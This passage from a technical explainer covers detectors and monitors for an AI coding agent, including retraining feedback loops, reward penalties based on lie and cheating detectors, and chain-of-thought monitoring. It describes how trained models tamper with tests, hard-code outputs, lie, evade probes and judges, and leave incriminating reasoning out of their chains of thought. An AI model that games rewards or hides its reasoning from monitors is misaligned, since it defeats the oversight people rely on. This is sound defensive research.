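Here e is the round number, and h gives the risk that remains after people act on the previous score. The slope of h is negative because a higher score leads to a stronger intervention, which lowers the risk. A falling curve meets the line ρₑ = ρₑ₋₁ at exactly one point, so only one score can stay the same from one round to the next. A score above that point leads to one below it, and vice versa.

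By their first theorem, the scores converge if the interventions respond weakly enough to the score and the risk responds weakly enough to the interventions. If the slope at the crossing point is −1 or steeper, the scores never reach that point unless they start there, and they end up alternating between two values.

A straight line shows both cases. Let the risk without any intervention be 0.8, and let

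**new risk = 0.8 − c × old score**

where c measures how much harm the interventions prevent for each point of score:

| Round | Score if c = 0.5 | Score if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Eventually | 0.53 | Alternates |

Perdomo and colleagues' condition gives the same result. With squared error, γ and β are both 2 and the sensitivity ε is c, so retraining converges if c is below 1. Retraining becomes less stable as the interventions become more effective.

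### Why a stable score can leave more harm

With c = 0.5, the stable score of 0.53 is accurate, since 53% of these cases now end in harm. If the company had kept the original score of 0.8, the interventions would have been stronger and the risk would have been 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Retraining therefore made the score accurate but raised the rate of harm by a third, from 40% to 53%. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues give a similar example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment. The score might settle at 30%, prompting milder treatment that keeps the risk at 30%.

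Part of that difference comes from giving less treatment, so Liley and colleagues also compare scores that lead to the same total amount of treatment. In their hypothetical example, half of the patients have an untreated risk of 27% and half have a risk of 73%. Naive updating settles on scores of 23% and 63%, and 42.8% of all patients then have the bad outcome. Giving the first group a score of 0 and the second a score of 1 uses the same total amount of treatment and lowers that share to 42.3%. The gain is small, but it comes from scores that are wrong as predictions and better at directing treatment to where it works. The worst case is much worse. Fybish and Susnjak cite a result that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model.

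A more accurate fitting method can also do worse than a crude one when it is fitted to data that interventions have changed. Liley and colleagues simulated patients and gave them a crude score with two values, about 73% and 20%, which was off by 12.4 percentage points on average. Logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve of the right shape for these patients, was off by 5.6 points when nobody intervened. When it was fitted to outcomes that followed interventions based on the crude score, it was off by 19.7 points. The interventions had lowered the risk of the high-scoring group and raised that of the low-scoring group, as happens when a hospital moves staff from low-scoring patients to high-scoring ones. This created a jump in risk between the groups, which a smooth curve can't follow. Someone who compared 12.4 with 19.7 might reject the better method. Liley and colleagues recommend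 fitting both methods to data from the same period before choosing between them.

### Keeping the training data usable

Unlike hospitals, the company can partly remedy this by labeling attempts instead of successes. The retrained detector would then still score the 278 episodes in week 2 of the first table at 65%. This works best when the blocked command shows what the agent was trying to do. If the harm is visible only in its result, the company needs one of the remedies below. In either case, it should train only on the part of an episode before the first block, because the agent's later actions are a response to the block.

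The company can set aside a random hold-out, a share of episodes exempt from the detector, and retrain on those. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues stress that patients who received a score but no treatment can't replace such a hold-out. A doctor who sees a score may change a patient's care in other ways, and the patients whom doctors leave untreated differ from the rest.

To choose the size of the hold-out, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues weigh the two costs described earlier. With N episodes a week and n of them in the hold-out, the company wants to minimize

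**k₁n + k₂(n) × (N − n)**

where k₁ is the extra harm per exempted episode and k₂(n) is the extra harm per remaining episode from a detector that learned from only n examples. The company's detector prevents 180 harms in 10,000 episodes, so k₁ is 0.018. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues assume in their main proof that squared prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If k₂(n) is simply 1/n, the totals are:

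| Episodes in the hold-out | Extra harm in the hold-out | Extra harm elsewhere | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.6 | 49 | 53 |
| 750 | 13.5 | 12 | 26 |
| 2,000 | 36 | 4 | 40 |

The best hold-out size is about 750 episodes, but this depends heavily on k₂, which the company would have to estimate by training detectors on samples of different sizes. If the exempted episodes run in a sealed replica, k₁ falls and a larger hold-out makes sense.

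A blocking detector does nothing to the 9,722 episodes below its threshold, so their outcomes are already usable and the company needs to exempt only some of the flagged episodes. Exempting 1,000 random episodes would allow 18 harms that the detector could have blocked, and would yield about 20 harmful examples in all. Letting a random tenth of the flagged episodes continue would also allow 18 harms, but it would yield about 38 harmful examples, because the company can add all 20 that the detector missed. When retraining, the company then has to give each released episode ten times the weight of an unflagged one.

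The company could pool the weeks instead of training only on the latest. With c = 1 in the straight-line example, training on all past outcomes gives a risk estimate of 0.8, then 0.4, where it stays. Fybish and Susnjak describe a more refined method, affine risk minimization, that combines several earlier rounds of training to improve convergence. Pooling stops the oscillation, but the estimate remains too low because the untreated risk is still 0.8. The company's threshold makes this worse. Harm occurred in 32% of the 278 episodes when one silent week and one blocking week are combined, so the pooled detector would stop blocking them.

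The silent week alone gives an unbiased answer, but that answer goes out of date. Liley and colleagues point out that if the harm behind the flags later seems to have changed, it is hard to tell whether the interventions or outside conditions caused the change. Finding out usually takes further measurements.

The company could model the intervention by recording the old score and whether a block followed, giving both to the new model as inputs, and using it to predict the risk without a block. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculate the extra error from leaving these inputs out. If each prediction shifts the outcome by α times its value, a model trained while one detector was in use has an extra squared-error loss of α²d² once another takes over, where d² is the average squared difference between the two detectors' scores. The loss therefore grows with how much the update changes the scores.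 Adding the inputs doesn't remove the need for positivity, so the company still needs some randomness or strong assumptions.

Liley and colleagues prefer modelling to a hold-out where possible, because it allows the most flexibility. In a hospital, modelling would require measuring patients again after the intervention. They also suggest keeping the score fixed and adjusting the interventions. For the company, this could mean changing what a block does without changing the detector.

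Liley and colleagues use the term *successive adjuvancy* for adding a second detector to the first. The first detector and its interventions stay in place, and the second triggers further interventions. The second detector then operates in the same conditions that produced its training data. In a simplified case with one adjustable measurement, they prove that repeated additions can bring everyone to nearly the same risk, though under some intervention rules the scores become chaotic instead, and the resources required may have no limit. This part of the preprint did not go through peer review.

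If the company trained a second detector on data from weeks when the first one was blocking episodes, the second would be trained to catch the 20 harmful episodes that the first misses. If it caught half of them and also flagged 1% of harmless episodes, it would prevent 10 more broken patches but raise up to 98 more false alarms. The company could never switch off the first detector, because the second would have learned to classify the episodes that the first blocks as harmless.

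If the agent, its tools and its tasks have stayed the same, keeping the original detector is better than any of these remedies. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues justify the hold-out by assuming that the risk without intervention keeps drifting, so both an old score and a naively updated one perform worse over time.

### When the agent is learning too

Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at different times produces the same data. This assumption fails for an agent in training, because its weights carry the effects of earlier detectors. Kehrenberg and colleagues survey a "stateful" version of the theory, in which the data depend on both the model and the previous round's data. Retraining still converges in this version, but only if both dependences are weak.

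The distribution map is also the result of optimization, which adds a further difficulty. This is true of strategic classification too, which Perdomo and colleagues simulated on a credit-scoring dataset. Their applicants incurred a penalty that rose with the square of each change they made to their data, so a small change in the classifier produced a small response. An agent choosing between two routes can respond much more abruptly. In the earlier example, when the intervention is shutdown, the harmful route has a higher average reward than the safe route as long as the detector catches less than 7/9 of attempts. The harmful route's average reward is 2.07 at a recall of 77% and 1.98 at 78%, compared with 2 for the safe route. A fully trained agent would therefore always take the harmful route at 77% and never at 78%. Real training may stop well short of that, and the change may be gradual,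 but we cannot assume this when applying the theory.

An agent that is still being trained can set off a cycle that a hold-out doesn't prevent. For example, if training teaches the agent to stop editing tests, the hold-out correctly shows that it has stopped, and a detector retrained on recent episodes has no test edits to learn from. The detector's recall on test edits may then fall below the break-even point, and if the agent tries one again in later training, the reward reinforces it. This can happen even when every label is correct, because a hold-out shows what the current agent would do without a block, but not what it would have learned to do without the detector.

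The company should therefore keep its old examples of harm that the agent no longer causes, and test every new detector on them before using it. These examples cover only known kinds of harm, so the detector may still miss new kinds that emerge when its score is used as a training penalty (the subject of the next section).

The theory does little to predict how a real agent would respond. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) confirms that the standard convergence results still require the data to respond weakly to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. When the response is strong but smooth, stable models exist, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* cites a proof that finding them is PPAD-hard, so no fast general method is known. Neural networks also violate the curvature assumption. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe versions of the convergence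 results that avoid it, either by stating the condition in terms of the model's outputs or by accepting an approximately stable model.

There seems to be no dataset that records a real distribution map, meaning how the data change depending on which model is deployed, and most experiments add an invented response to real data. To measure one, a bank would have to try out many models on its customers and perhaps wait years for their reactions. A company that develops an agent can instead train copies of it in a sandbox against detectors with different recall, and see whether tampering fades gradually as recall rises or stops all at once.

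## Penalising an agent with a detector's score during training

Researchers have trained language models against detectors of varying quality, with lies and coding shortcuts as the harm. Some models became honest, while others kept misbehaving in most of their answers in ways the detector missed. How training turns a penalty into a change in behaviour helps explain why the results differ so much.

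### From a penalty to a change in behaviour

Policy-gradient training makes responses with above-average reward more likely by moving the model's weights in the direction

**∇J = E[A(y) ∇ log π(y | x)]**

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and ∇ is the change of weights that raises a quantity fastest. The advantage A(y) measures how much better than average the response did.

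Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If response i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation**

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at a bug it can't fix. Seven fail without tampering and get a reward of 0, and one passes by tampering and gets a reward of 1. The tampering attempt has an advantage of 2.65. If a penalty cuts its reward to 0.1, the advantage is still 2.65, because dividing by the standard deviation of the eight rewards cancels the change in scale. If the penalty cuts the reward to −0.1, the advantage becomes −2.65. Real attempts vary more, which makes the change less abrupt, but a penalty that almost cancels the gain from tampering may still have very little effect.

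Training usually also includes a KL term, which holds the model near a reference model π₀, often the version from which training started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two models' responses differ, and training maximizes

**average reward − β × E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]**

A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. In a fully trained model, the odds of one response against another are the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(reward gap/β). Suppose an evasive answer earns 1 more than a truthful one, and the reference model gives one evasive answer for every 100,000 truthful ones. With β = 0.1 the multiplier is about 22,000, so the trained model gives about 22 evasive answers for every 100 truthful ones. With β = 1 the multiplier is about 2.7, so it gives about 3 for every 100,000.

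GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that the model learns from its own current responses. If one of those responses evades the detector, the reward immediately reinforces it. DPO (direct preference optimization) is off-policy. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs, each with the better response labelled, so the model gets no feedback on which of its current responses would evade the detector.

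### A lie detector that influences the labels

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested both methods. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question, a truthful answer and an answer that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a simple classifier to detect the lies from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model.

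The detector then helped label the remaining pairs. Cundy and Gleave simulated cheap reviewers who preferred a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it. If it did, an expensive reviewer took over and penalized the lie. An undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. Reviewers chose an answer worth a over one worth b with probability eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ), so they preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time. The formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper states 5%.

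DPO trained the language model directly on these choices. For GRPO, a reward model first learned to predict the choices, and the language model was then trained to maximise the predicted reward. Neither method used the detector after the labelling. GPT-4o judged whether the trained models' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

With GRPO, models trained with a high-recall detector were mostly honest, but once recall fell below about 70% to 75%, over 85% of answers were deceptive. The exact turning point is uncertain. In an appendix, it is about 60% for the same reward model and about 75% for a stronger one that learned from the true rewards.

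The models did more than learn that lying earns a higher reward on average. If a model lied at random and the detector caught a share q of its lies, the average reward for lying would be 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, which exceeds the reward of 1 for telling the truth only if q is below 1/3. Cundy and Gleave do not make this comparison. Using the reviewers' choices instead of the rewards raises the break-even point to 38%, still far below the recall at which the models turned deceptive. The models most likely learned which lies get past the detector, and the detector used in labelling did miss nearly all of the deceptive models' lies.

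At realistic levels of recall, DPO models lied in fewer than 25% of answers, compared with 22% for the Llama model before any of this training. Their rate of lying rose gradually as recall fell, roughly as one would expect if they had learned the reviewers' general preference for lies without learning to tailor their own lies. However, DPO usually produces somewhat weaker models than on-policy training does.

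High recall seems to protect GRPO models partly by leaving the reward model few undetected lies to learn from. With about 62,000 pairs left to label, a detector with 60% recall misses almost 25,000 lies, and one with 95% recall misses about 3,000. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this explains everything. As recall fell from 88% to 70%, the share of undetected lies that the stronger reward model recognized rose from about 35% to about 55%, while the share of deceptive answers rose from about 25% to about 90%.

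The KL term mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a recall of about 68%, models trained with β below 0.05 gave undetected deceptive answers about 90% of the time, and deception fell towards zero as β rose. At a recall of about 91%, changing β made much less difference. Both detectors used the same classifier, but the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 0.1% in the first and 1% in the second. A company that raised the threshold to reduce false alarms for its reviewers could easily move from the safe side of the turning point to the unsafe side without noticing.

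Evasion left a trace in the scores. Cundy and Gleave compared three models on 100 prompts:

| Training method | Recall of the detector used in labelling | Answers that were lies | Detector scores of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% | Much like those of truthful answers |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% | Nearly all below the threshold, but many far above those of truthful answers |
| DPO | 82% | 15% | Clearly raised, although most answers were truthful |

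A lower threshold would have exposed the model that lied in 93% of its answers, but it would also have raised more false alarms. For the DPO model, it would mostly have flagged true answers. So a cluster of scores just below the threshold is a reason to suspect evasion, as mentioned earlier, but not proof of it.

All these scores came from the original model's activations as it read the answers, so the trained model could lower a lie's score only by changing the content of its answer. Later experiments found that when a detector reads the activations of the model being trained, the model can also evade it by changing its own internal workings.

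### Larger models and unfamiliar data

It was unclear whether these results would hold for larger models. Their activations separate lies from truth more cleanly, which helps the detector, but a larger reward model may also learn faster which lies go unpunished. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion. The same β lets models of different sizes drift by different amounts, so they adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near 0.15.

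With a detector recall of 99%, undetected deception fell from 34% of answers in the smallest Llama model to 14% in the largest. The trend was robust at recalls of 80% and above, and noisier below that. Few experiments used the largest model.

Better detection accounts for only part of this. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the final rate of undetected deception depended about equally on how strongly the reward model preferred undetected lies and on how deceptive the reference model already was. Larger reference models lied less, and the KL term kept the trained models close to them. A company whose agent already tampers before the penalty starts can't rely on the KL term to keep tampering low.

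The 14% presumably includes some lies that the training detector would have flagged. The study counted a lie as undetected if it scored below 0.999, a threshold at which Cundy and Gleave's detector caught only about 80% of lies. A detector set to 99% recall uses a lower threshold. Even so, deception in 14% of answers is a lot for a detector with such high recall.

The method also works poorly on unfamiliar data. At 90% recall, a detector trained on the same dataset flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers and 1.9% of honest Qwen answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried detectors trained on other collections of true and false statements, which flagged 3.7% to 14% of honest Llama answers and 43% to 67% of honest Qwen answers. At a 43% false-alarm rate, the company would have about 4,200 false alarms a week among its 9,800 harmless episodes.

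Training the detector on text from other models caused a similar problem. At high recall, this detector flagged more than half of the truthful answers that the 8-billion-parameter model generated itself. Training the detector on the model's own text largely avoided this.

A cheaper version of the scheme has no reviewer to check the flags, so every flagged answer gets −1, whether or not it is true. This is closer to what a company does when it subtracts a penalty for each flag. Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs suggested that deception rises again at recalls above 90%, where false positives become common, though one unusually deceptive model accounted for much of the rise. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no significant increase in deception, even with a detector from another dataset that flagged up to about half of the honest answers. Neither study measured how useful the answers were,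 so both could have missed a model becoming less helpful to avoid false alarms.

### A penalty on coding shortcuts

In both studies the detector's judgement reached the model only through labels. Jiang and colleagues put the detector's score directly into the reward, which is what most people mean by penalizing an agent. Their coding agent, Qwen3-8B, earned

**R − λψ**

where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if not, ψ is the detector's score between 0 and 1, and λ is the penalty weight. Each of the 120 training steps used GRPO on eight attempts at one problem, and every 20 steps the researchers tried the agent on 60 problems it had not trained on. The test files were read-only, so the agent could cheat only in its own code. A language model judged which passing solutions were honest.

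Without a penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. (Two of the paper's tables give different figures for one of these baselines, which may have been 93%.) With penalty weights of 2 and 10, the share fell to 1–5%. The agent also learned to solve more problems honestly, doing so in 27–32% of attempts, compared with 5–8% without the penalty. Some of those solutions still failed the hidden tests, but the share of attempts that passed both sets of tests rose from 3–6% to 16–17%.

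Smaller weights worked much less well. These results come from runs in which some training problems had a wrong visible test, so that no honest solution could pass:

| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheat | Attempts that pass honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

The detector was not at fault, since it scored the cheats close to 0.9 at both of the lower weights. The problem was arithmetic. A passing cheat with score ψₛ earns 1 − λψₛ, and an honest failure with score ψ_f earns −λψ_f, so the cheat earns less only if

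**λ > 1 / (ψₛ − ψ_f)**

At λ = 1, cheats had an average detector score of 0.89 and honest failures 0.05, so a cheat still earned 0.11 and an honest failure −0.05. A cheat would earn less than an honest failure only if λ were above about 1.2. With eight attempts at an impossible problem, GRPO at λ = 1 therefore reinforces the cheat even though the detector gave it a high score. A high AUC doesn't rule this out, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the distance between them.

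The arithmetic doesn't fully explain the results. When Jiang and colleagues continued some of the runs at λ = 1, cheating disappeared by steps 260 to 360. At λ = 0.5 they also tried a *self-report probe*, which reads the model's activations when it is asked whether it answered truthfully. This probe reduced the reward for cheating by less, yet the agent cheated less under it (53% of passing solutions against 81%). They don't explain this result.

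A large weight also multiplies the penalty on honest work. Late in training, an early version of the self-report probe gave honest solutions an average score of about 0.2. At λ = 10, that is a penalty of 2 points, twice the reward for passing. Over ten longer runs, honest passes fell from 18.5% of attempts at step 120 to 2.2% at step 360, and by then the agent submitted no solution in 90% of attempts. Cheating was zero, so anyone who tracked only cheating would have called the runs a success. With a probe trained on more complete labels, honest passes stayed at about 26%.

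For a given detector, the penalty weight λ has to be large enough that a recognized shortcut earns less reward than an honest failure, and small enough that an honest success earns more than doing nothing. If the detector gives honest successes a score of ψₕ and doing nothing a score close to zero, the upper limit is about 1/ψₕ. That limit was 5 for the early probe and around 200 for the researchers' own detector, whose penalty took about 0.05 points off honest solutions at λ = 10.

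### The detector that failed

Jiang and colleagues also tried their word-based detector, which reads only the finished files, as a penalty with λ = 10. Its AUC on the agent's passing solutions was 0.96 at first but had fallen to 0.14 by step 240, when 46% of passing solutions in training were again cheats.

Cheats now mostly scored lower than honest solutions, so the penalty usually fell more heavily on honest solutions. Of the 344 cheats in this later period, 339 scored below 0.5. An activation-based detector that was not used in the training still flagged 96% of them.

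If the company's agent learned to evade the detector this well, the detector would catch about 3 of the 200 harmful episodes a week. With the usual 98 false alarms, it would raise 101 flags, one more than for an agent that never tampered.

Most of the cheats came from a few runs, so the final AUC is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.78. Some detectors of finished code are less fragile. One that combined 22 features of the files kept an AUC of 0.98 over the same period, and 1.2% of passing solutions on new problems were cheats. Another that used only 7 of those features let 10.5% through in the first 120 steps.

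The activation-based penalty held up better. Its AUC on the agent's own passing solutions stayed between 0.89 and 0.98 through step 360, though these figures are rough because so few cheats were left to rank. Jiang and colleagues suggest a reason after comparing activations before and after training. The direction of the difference between cheating and honest code barely changed (a cosine of 0.95, where 1 means no change), but the cosine was only 0.61 at the token the self-report probe reads. The first figure averages over hundreds of tokens and the second uses one, which may explain some of the gap.

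These runs were short and used one main model, and nobody searched for ways around the detector. The read-only prompt also allowed the shortcut, so the penalty had to counteract an instruction as well as a reward. The penalty might work better on an agent that hasn't been told to cheat, but such an agent might also find more varied ways to cheat. A smaller experiment used another model, Qwen3.5-4B, in a set-up adapted from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which also used probes as penalties. Seven of ten runs ended in cheating without a penalty, compared with two of ten with one.

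### When accurate detectors still fail

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) report less encouraging results in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They built three tasks in which the small model Qwen3-4B learns to cheat without being prompted to. In the coding task, it can overwrite the function that runs the tests. They penalised cheating using either a probe on the model's activations or a language model acting as judge, and ran every experiment ten times. The model still learned to cheat in most runs with a simple penalty based on either detector.

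The pattern of a detector's errors mattered more than its accuracy. Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These did at least as well as real detectors with equal or higher accuracy before training. When errors are random, the model has no pattern to learn, so the outcome depends on average reward. With 90% accuracy, cheating earned about 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real detector misses particular kinds of cheating, and the model can move towards those, after which the accuracy measured before training no longer applies.

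With probes, this happened in two stages. At first the model exploited mistakes that the probe would also have made on the original model's activations, which Wong and colleagues call *semantic evasion*. Later, once cheating was already common, the activations themselves shifted, so the probe gave the trained model a lower score than the original model for the same text. They call this *representation evasion*, and it worries them more because it could also mislead other tools that read activations. Both kinds arose even though the training used the probe's score only as an ordinary penalty in the reward, with no connection to the probe's inner workings.

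The detectors were trained very differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues'. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs on 133,009 labelled runs of the same model on the same kind of problem, whereas the probes that failed were trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from three unpenalised runs of their own task, it suppressed cheating well. The activations didn't shift in repeats of those three runs, but in seven new runs, which differed mainly in the order of the training problems, they shifted about as much as with the weaker probes. In those new runs, the model had begun to evade the probe, even though cheating never became common.

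Stronger judges also lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had scored about the same beforehand. Letting a judge reason before answering helped one model and made another worse. Agents that learned to evade the judge used in training could also evade judges that had no role in it. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three unused judges fell by 30% to 34%. An unused detector is therefore a weaker check if it resembles the one used in training. The 96% in Jiang and colleagues' experiment came from an activation-based detector checking a word-based one, and that difference is probably a large part of why the figure stayed high.

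Wong and colleagues then varied how much of the reward came from the detector. When penalties were small or rare, the model cheated openly despite sometimes losing reward, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with weights of 1 and below. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but tended to come with larger shifts in activations, though that correlation was weak (−0.24, compared with −0.65 for cheating). With the most extreme penalty, which was proportional to the score and twice as large as the reward for a correct answer, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers.

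They also tried dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them. With probes, this completely prevented the shift in activations, because once an attempt had passed, the model gained nothing by lowering its score further. But some cheating still got through and earned its full reward. With judges, dropping attempts brought no benefit.

Easier problems reduced cheating without any change to the detector. All the unpenalized runs ended in cheating when the model could solve 20% of the problems at the start, but only 60% of them did when it could solve 49%, and cheating began about 70 steps later on average. When the model can already solve more of the problems, training has more honest solutions to reinforce.

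Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks, using lower thresholds, easier problems and either stronger judges or dropped attempts. In a medical chat task, where cheating meant agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both kinds of detector reduced cheating to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where cheating meant inventing facts, the improved judge reduced cheating by 86 percentage points, but the probe reduced it by only 9. The probe had caught 68% of the cheating in its own training data but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during the model's training.

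### Whether to train against a detector at all

Many researchers hold that nobody should ever train against a detector. Cundy and Gleave, whose results are among the more favourable, agree that it is generally unwise. They point out that their method leaves the incentive to lie in place, because the best possible policy is still to lie whenever the lie will go undetected. Failure is also worse when a company penalises flags. Without the penalty, the detector still shows any tampering, but if the agent responds to the penalty by evading the detector, the company suffers the same harm and loses its usual way of seeing it.

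The opposing argument is that training without a penalty is often worse. Without one, Jiang and colleagues' agent cheated in most of its passing solutions, and knowing about the cheating did not stop the training from reinforcing it. The penalty nearly eliminated the cheating, and the agent solved more problems. A ban on all such training, based on the failures of weaker detectors, would have prevented this improvement.

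The disagreement is about whether the agent will learn to exploit the detector's mistakes before it learns to work honestly. On present evidence, it often will if the detector was trained on other data or misses more than about a quarter of the harm. This seems much less likely when the detector's recall is above 90% on the agent's own behaviour, a detected shortcut gets less reward than an honest failure, and the agent can succeed honestly on a good share of its tasks. A strong KL penalty adds protection, but Cundy and Gleave doubt that it is practical for the largest models, because developers now train reasoning models with smaller and smaller KL coefficients (β). They also expect larger models to learn from fewer undetected examples, so the detector would need higher recall.

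The company's coding agent meets only some of these conditions. Its detector's recall averages 90%, but the recall assumed earlier for hard-coded outputs is 25%, well below any turning point in these experiments. Penalising flags now would probably move the agent from editing tests to hard-coding. The company should first reduce the reward for hard-coding and collect examples of it from its own agent to retrain the detector. If it then adds a penalty, it should measure recall repeatedly during training on the agent's current behaviour, and keep a different kind of detector out of training. Penalising the agent's written reasoning carries a further risk, because people also read that reasoning to find out what the agent is doing.

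## Monitoring an agent's written reasoning while it is being trained

After failing to repair a function, the coding agent might write in its chain of thought, "The tests check only three inputs, so I can return those answers directly," and then edit the file. A monitor that reads this sentence can flag the episode before the agent edits the file, earlier than a detector of test edits or hard-coded outputs could. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, quote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" as typical of what misbehaving models write.

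The agent could hard-code the outputs without writing this sentence, so the sentence is still a symptom. How much a monitor can rely on it depends on why the agent writes it.

### Why intentions appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons. On hard tasks, a model may *need* to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Information flows from earlier layers to later ones. To use a late layer's result in an earlier layer, the model has to write it as a token and read it again, so any long enough series of steps must pass through the text. Models learn from human writing and by default use words in their ordinary sense, so people can usually follow the reasoning.

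On easier tasks, a model may tend to write out its plans without needing to. Training usually rewards only the final result, so a plan to cheat can stay in the reasoning even when training penalises any sign of it in the answer.

Monitoring written reasoning gives stronger assurance when the agent needs that reasoning to cause harm, but much of the harm in the running example does not require it. An agent can delete a test with one command and no planning, though disguising hard-coded outputs as a real fix takes more thought. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found the same pattern when they looked for misbehaviour that a monitor had missed. In their tests of harmful behaviour, the only clear cases came from tasks with broken tools, where the agent just had to claim that it had done the work. Even on hard tasks, the agent needs to write out only some of its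 reasoning, which may not include the incriminating part.

Models also leave things out of their written reasoning even when nobody has trained them to. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Those figures may overstate the problem, since later research found that a hint can shape the written steps even when the model doesn't mention it.

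### Penalising the reasoning directly

As *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* notes, OpenAI showed in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning can keep misbehaving while its reasoning no longer reveals this to the monitor. The agent has the same incentive as in the previous section, but it can now lower its score more easily, by leaving one sentence out of its reasoning and tampering as before.

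Guan and colleagues created such pressure in two training runs to check whether their tests would detect it. One run rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model's monitorability dropped sharply, mostly because its reasoning became much shorter. Later the length stabilised but monitorability kept falling, and some of the reasoning consisted of single filler words such as "Weasel".

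The other run penalised any mention of three topics, including reward hacking. Monitorability fell slightly in the tests with impossible coding tasks and hardly changed in the other 12 evaluations. Guan and colleagues suspect that the topics rarely came up during training. Penalising a few topics may therefore reduce monitorability mainly on related tasks. That is reassuring in general, but not for the company, whose main concern is reward hacking on coding tasks. An average over many kinds of behaviour could hide a drop in monitorability on those tasks.

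Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. OpenAI's policy is not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, but it discovered that it had done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

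### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

Suppose the company keeps every grader away from the reasoning and penalises only what the agent does. Let x be the task, z the reasoning and y the visible output, including commands. The agent writes z first and then y, so policy-gradient training moves the weights in the direction

**∇J = E[A(y) × (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z))]**

The advantage A(y) depends only on the output y. But it also multiplies the term for the reasoning z, so training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a well-rewarded output.

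Suppose the agent tampers on a set of impossible tasks, half the time after frank reasoning and half the time after bland reasoning. It leaves a revealing comment in the code in 80% of cases after frank reasoning and 30% after bland reasoning, and a monitor of outputs catches these comments. If the reward is 1 for an undetected pass and 0 for a detected one, the average reward is 0.2 after frank reasoning and 0.7 after bland reasoning. Training therefore makes bland reasoning more common, even though no grader reads the reasoning and the agent tampers as often as before.

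*Output Supervision* identifies this mechanism and a simpler one, generalisation, in which a model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may start to produce safe-looking reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights often produce both the reasoning and the output. *Output Supervision* introduces two mitigations and reports that they improve the combination of monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

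To mitigate this, the company could apply the output penalty only to the equation's term for y and let the task reward alone adjust z. Frank and bland reasoning would then both receive a reward of 1 in the example, so the reward would favour neither. This doesn't prevent generalisation from the output to the reasoning, because the two share weights. To prevent that, the company would have to use separate weights for each, for instance by using two models.

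Human raters can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning. If they see the reasoning when they compare the model's answers, it may influence their preferences. A reward model trained on those preferences can then pass them on to the model, even if the reward model is not given the reasoning during that training. Length limits add pressure too, because they push the model to write less.

Korbak and colleagues warn that repairing training tasks based on what an agent's reasoning reveals might put a subtler, evolutionary pressure on that reasoning over several runs. Suppose 100 of the company's tasks have a flaw that the agent exploits, and its reasoning mentions the exploit in 80 of them. The company reads the reasoning and repairs those 80. In the next training run, the only exploits that still earn a reward are those the agent didn't mention the first time. The repairs are still worth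 making, because 80 fewer flaws means fewer chances to learn cheating. The company can weaken the side effect by also searching for flaws with hidden tests, which find exploits just as easily when the reasoning doesn't mention them.

Choosing between models by what a monitor finds has a similar effect. Suppose the company trains three candidates and releases the one with the fewest true flags:

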